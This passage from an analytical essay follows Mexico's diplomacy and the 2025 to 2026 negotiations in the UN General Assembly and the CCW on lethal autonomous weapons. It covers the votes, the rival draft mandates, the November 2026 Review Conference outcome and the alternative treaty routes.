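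Stop Killer Robots called the resolution extremely disappointing because it did not reflect the majority's wish to start negotiations. The majority seems to have been less determined than the campaign implied. By the campaign's own count, only 42 states had joined a September 2025 statement in the GGE declaring themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. Some of the other governments that backed the resolution in November may well want a treaty, but they could vote for this text without committing to one.

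Mexico was asking for more than was in the resolution it sponsored. On 8 October its chargé d'affaires at the UN had called for a binding instrument without delay or preconditions, and said that the GGE's chair had already identified the elements needed to begin (Buenrostro Massieu, 2025, *Intervención de la Emb. Alicia Buenrostro Massieu*).

### AI in nuclear command

In the same speech, Buenrostro Massieu proposed that the First Committee urgently address the use of AI in nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders direct the use of nuclear weapons. She warned that AI could one day make decisions about using them. On 6 November the committee approved a resolution on these risks by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Only eight states abstained on the autonomous weapons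 text that day, which suggests that far more governments hesitate to tell nuclear powers how to run their arsenals.

### 2026: a call for negotiations

The wording became much stronger in 2026. On 29 October the First Committee approved a text asking the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on these weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. India, which in 2023 had opposed a text that only asked for opinions, did not vote against this one. Earlier that month Mexico and six other states had made their own proposal for negotiations in Geneva.

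No vote by the full Assembly had been reported as of 5 December 2026, though it had adopted the previous two texts on 1 or 2 December in earlier years. A vote would repeat a request that the CCW's November conference has since answered with two more years of work, without settling whether the result will be binding.

Even this text would not open negotiations. The Assembly convened a conference for the nuclear ban treaty, but on autonomous weapons it has addressed its requests for a text to the CCW, where Russia, the United States or Israel can still block one. "An instrument" also need not mean a treaty. The sponsors have been able to ask for more each year without losing many votes, partly because supporting the request requires very little of states.

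### The dispute over a second forum

Before the 2023 Assembly vote, Russia called the GGE the "only and best forum" because all the key states working on these weapons take part and the group balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. It said moving the subject to the UN would dilute the group's work and divide the discussion. India voted with Russia. The United States voted for the resolution but also rejected any parallel process. It considered the CCW "uniquely appropriate" because delegations there include military, legal and technical experts.

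The concern about dividing the work between Geneva and New York is reasonable. The two bodies might adopt different definitions, so a loitering munition could count as autonomous under one text but not the other. Governments could then follow whichever rules were less strict. Countries with few diplomats would also struggle to cover both sets of talks.

The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel also have seats in the General Assembly, which weakens the point about the major military powers. They would lose their veto by moving there. The main drawback of changing forums is that they could still refuse to join a treaty adopted over their objections, as the nuclear powers did in 2017. Military expertise does not depend on the forum, since a government can send the same officers and lawyers to New York.

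Mexico replies that the Assembly is a legitimate multilateral space for dealing with these weapons, which is the reason it gave in 2025 for sponsoring the first two resolutions. Like Russia, it opposes fragmentation, but Russia objects to splitting the work between forums, while Mexico objects to separating autonomous weapons from the wider UN discussion of military AI. Mexico's argument therefore does not address the danger of two competing sets of rules.

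The resolutions themselves are a better answer to the danger of a parallel process. None of them contains a rival draft, and since 2025 they have directed the work back to Geneva. The New York consultations came closest to a parallel process, and the Assembly did not renew them. Many supporters never wanted to leave the CCW. Argentina, for example, voted for the 2023 resolution but noted that it had joined other countries in proposing a new protocol to the convention.

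Mexico has also criticised the Assembly. In October 2025, Buenrostro Massieu complained that the First Committee had become a place where states trade accusations and explain why disarmament cannot advance. Treaty supporters have so far used the Assembly mainly to put pressure on the CCW. In October 2026, for example, Belgium, an original sponsor of the 2025 resolution, warned that confidence in the convention would suffer if the review conference failed to adopt a treaty mandate.

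## The 2026 proposal to start negotiations and what came of it

In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE that 42 states, including Mexico, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, the group's draft outline of an instrument. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 39 parties to the CCW and three observers (Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand). The 42 states accepted that the text was unfinished, but thought the remaining disputes could be settled during the negotiations.

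The signatories committed themselves to less than Mexico wanted. They asked for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be a treaty, and only "within the CCW". The cautious wording probably helped attract France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, which all have large arms industries. Stop Killer Robots pointed out that some signatories had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 complained in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that Britain did not sign.

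Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined in November 2025, bringing the total to 46. The working paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted to the parties' annual meeting that month lists only 44, omitting Malawi and Samoa. Support grew much more in March 2026, when the CCW's African members backed negotiations as a group. By the morning of 4 September 2026, 47 states had signed an updated version of Brazil's statement and 76 had backed negotiations on the text in some form, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, more than half of its 128 parties.

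All these states had endorsed drafts that circulated between May 2025 and 31 August 2026. On 4 September, the GGE adopted a weaker version after a few delegations forced it to remove several safeguards. The majority had therefore backed negotiations on the basis of a stronger text than the one negotiators would inherit.

The GGE's mandate ran out in 2026, so the parties had to decide at their Seventh Review Conference in November what would follow it. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, had warned in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty elsewhere if the conference reached no agreement.

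### What the seven states proposed

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted a draft mandate for the conference to adopt. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand had also sponsored the 2006 proposal on cluster munitions. Løvold (2026) sets out the draft mandate's terms in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. He writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

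The seven wanted states to negotiate a sixth protocol to the CCW. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so the United States and Russia could have let the talks go ahead and then declined to join. They resisted anyway, which suggests they expected a protocol to affect them even if they stayed out, perhaps because allies and customers who joined could no longer buy certain weapons.

An expert group open to all parties would draft the protocol in three sessions in Geneva in 2027, totalling 25 days, whereas the GGE had been meeting for about ten days a year. The new group would have to submit a report containing the draft to the parties' annual meeting by the end of 2027. This was a very short deadline, since the GGE had needed three years for a nonbinding outline. The cluster munitions talks produced a treaty within 15 months of the first declaration, but only among states that had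 accepted the aim in advance.

The proposal listed no prohibitions or restrictions. It called for negotiators to build on the GGE's conclusions and recommendations, in particular the set of elements. This spared the sponsors an argument about what to ban before talks began, but it also meant starting from the text that the United States and Russia had just weakened.

On 22 October a group of 50 states, including Mexico, France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate. Britain was not among them, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

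### The rival designs

A day later Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference committee on the subject, released a compromise. Løvold reported that it kept the protocol and the word "negotiate" but allowed two years, with 15 days of talks in each. The total of 30 days was slightly more than the seven had proposed, but the talks would have ended a year later.

Britain, France and Germany preferred to leave the legal form open. This was consistent with the joint statements France and Germany had signed, which asked only for "an instrument". The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), a report in The Science Diplomat. Russia wanted open-ended discussions and, at most, voluntary guidelines.

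| Design | Legal form | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico and six others | New protocol | 2027 |
| Schialer (Peru) | New protocol | 2028 |
| United States | Nonbinding agreement | Five years |
| Russia | Voluntary guidelines | None |
| Mandate adopted on 21 November | "An instrument", legal force undecided | 2028 |

All of these designs kept the work inside the CCW, so none would have avoided the need for consensus. Opponents of a treaty still had a reason to want the words "by consensus" in the mandate. The convention and its rules of procedure never mention consensus, which leaves some room to argue that lesser decisions do not need it. A mandate that explicitly requires consensus prevents that argument for as long as the mandate lasts.

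### The conference of 16 to 21 November

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, a Monday, and threw the conference into disarray. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Schialer's plan still had the support of a clear majority early in the week, and that about a dozen states backed a one-year deadline like the one Mexico had proposed. Halfway through, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. La Voz de Michoacán's *Casi cien países apoyan tratado internacional para limitar armas autónomas* (2026) noted that Mexico was one of the 98. The Science Diplomat described the 98 more loosely as supporting a binding instrument or being open to one.

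Fewer states supported the more demanding versions of the request. In the General Assembly's First Committee, 163 states had voted for negotiations on an unspecified instrument. Ninety-eight were at least open to a binding one, 50 had called for a strict mandate, and only about a dozen wanted negotiations finished in a year.

By Thursday evening delegates had put all the operative parts of Schialer's text in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Some wanted it to say "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate". Under one heavily qualified sentence, the new document would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add rules only "where necessary". That was close to the American and Russian view that existing law is enough.

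The talks ran past their Friday deadline, with negotiators by then considering a nonbinding deal, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). From Friday afternoon to early Saturday, the task went through six versions in closed meetings, which Løvold recorded:

- negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain
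- negotiations on an ordinary protocol
- "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol"
- "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements"
- at around 2:00, to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions"
- by 3:30, to "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions

The third version would have been a tolerable result for Mexico because its presumption in favour of a protocol would have required opponents to argue for anything less. Under the later versions, treaty supporters have to make the case for a protocol without that presumption. The last change removed the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", the two halves of the two-tier approach.

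Russia refused even the 2:00 text, which no longer promised a treaty, because it contained the word "negotiate". Delegates said in the hallways that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions to accept any negotiations. Whether or not that was true, concessions on the legal form could not remove an objection to negotiating at all. The majority had made most of those concessions before the verb "negotiate" was replaced.

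*UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the conference ended shortly before five in the morning. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. Mexico and its six partners could have blocked this by objecting, but they let it through, much as Mexico had done with the minimal cluster munitions mandate in 2006. Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate for less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources". But the old mandate was expiring, so a refusal would have left the CCW with no work on autonomous weapons.

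### How much the new mandate allows

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but said people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Optimists can point to the wording of the new mandate, which calls for the instrument itself, whereas the 2023 mandate called for the GGE to "consider and formulate" a set of elements, in other words an outline.

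The verb Russia insisted on, "elaborate", is also less of a setback for Mexico than it sounds. In 2019 the General Assembly, acting on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted that treaty in 2024. Mexico lost more by the choice of the word "instrument", because the Assembly had specified a convention and the CCW has not.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, gave supporters some further encouragement by telling AFP that the process should work out which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which ones states can regulate instead, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). This fairly describes the two-tier approach, but it is his interpretation, and Russia had just had the corresponding words taken out.

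Campaigners thought the parties had put off the decision. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, spoke of "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Løvold argued that a later CCW meeting must still decide whether to adopt the result as a binding protocol, which gives opponents another chance to delay. That seems the better reading. The mandate does not rule out a treaty, but neither did the previous one, and Russia and the United States can still refuse at the end what they refused in November. At most, delegates will have a fuller text by then.

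### Staying with consensus

The two-year process appeals to Mexico mainly because the major military powers will take part. Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel all belong to the CCW, and rules they helped write would cover more weapons than any treaty without them. This route keeps all the arms producers in the talks, but several may still stay out of the finished protocol, since each state can decline to join it.

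The timing is poor, however. The work is due to end in 2028, before the next American president takes office in January 2029. The present administration voted against the Assembly's resolutions in 2025 and 2026, and even its predecessor, which had voted for the earlier ones, did not want a binding instrument.

Mexico also has a veto in the talks. If they produce guidelines that make weakly controlled weapons look acceptable, Mexico and its partners can refuse them, as a group of states refused the weak draft protocol on cluster munitions in 2011. Those states were protecting an existing treaty, but a refusal on autonomous weapons would leave only the general law of armed conflict, which Russia says is sufficient.

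### A conference under Article 8

Mexico could also use Article 8 of the CCW, under which 65 parties can start negotiations even if the others object. Stop Killer Robots (2026) presented this option to governments in August as an alternative to a decision by the review conference.

The proposal's prospects look promising because 70 parties had already supported negotiations by September, and an Article 8 conference would satisfy those that insist on staying within the CCW. But supporting a joint statement is easier than agreeing to a formal proposal that the United States and Russia oppose. If six of the 70 said no or didn't reply, the proposal would fall short of the support it needs unless other parties agreed to it.

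Article 8 allows such a conference to agree on a protocol "with the full participation of all States represented". This is usually read to mean that one objection would still block its adoption. More states would also be able to object, because North Korea and Iran, which are outside the CCW, could attend as full participants.

Some governments might argue that adopting a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention" means only adopting it at an international conference, which could set its own rules and allow voting. This argument has a little historical support, because several states in 1980 never accepted a strict consensus rule. But members would then begin by disputing whether their protocol belonged to the convention.

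An Article 8 conference would therefore give Mexico the negotiations on a treaty text that Russia has just refused, but participating states could still block a treaty. Arms-producing states could choose not to attend, though Russia and the United States would have good reason to take part, because a state that stays away cannot object. If they blocked the final draft, Mexico and other supporters could take it to another forum.

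### A General Assembly process

The General Assembly could convene a treaty conference that decides by vote, as it did for the nuclear weapons ban, so no single state could block the text. The negotiators could also cover policing and other uses outside war, which matters to Mexico because it wants the treaty to draw on human rights law. Mexico has been open to negotiating through the Assembly since at least 2023, when it welcomed possible action there during the conference in Costa Rica.

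The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea would probably stay out, since all four voted in October against even asking the CCW to negotiate. China and India are harder to predict. India no longer votes against the resolutions, and China says it would ban some systems, but neither has an obvious reason to accept rules that its rivals reject.

Losing the European arms producers, which have supported negotiations so far, is a greater risk for Mexico. In EU (2025), a working paper for the CCW, the EU called the convention "the relevant international forum" and expected it to "deliver concrete results by the end of 2026". Mexico can argue that a mandate for an instrument of unknown legal force is not a concrete result, and that EU members therefore have less reason to keep waiting for the convention to act. France or Germany could just as easily call the mandate a result and ask for patience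 until 2028. A treaty without the United States and Russia could still shape the market for these weapons if the large European exporters joined. Without those exporters, it would mostly bind countries that buy weapons or have few of them.

### A treaty among willing states

After the conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to seek rules outside the CCW. The fastest way would be to copy the cluster munitions process, in which a core group invited every government that accepted the aim of a ban. Participants could begin without a majority in the General Assembly, and could write prohibitions and deadlines without first getting Russia's agreement.

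But cluster munitions were an old weapon that many armies could do without, while European governments now see autonomous drones as part of their defence against Russia. Of the five states that gave notice of leaving the landmine treaty in 2025, only Finland signed that year's joint statement, even though it was cautious. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland did not sign, and neither did Ukraine or Britain. A process that began with a demand for a ban could lose these states, the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, and perhaps some of the 50 states that wanted a strict mandate inside the CCW.

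Pressure on governments outside the treaty may also work less well than it did with cluster munitions. An unexploded bomblet shows that someone used a cluster munition, but after a drone strike, investigators may find no evidence of whether a person or the software picked the target. That would make it hard to disprove a government's denial that it had used a banned weapon.

Even so, a process outside the CCW could affect the talks inside it, as the Oslo talks on cluster munitions did in 2007. For the threat of such a process to work before 2028, Mexico would need partners whose departure would worry the United States and Russia. But of the seven states that made the October proposal, only Brazil and Belgium are sizeable arms exporters.
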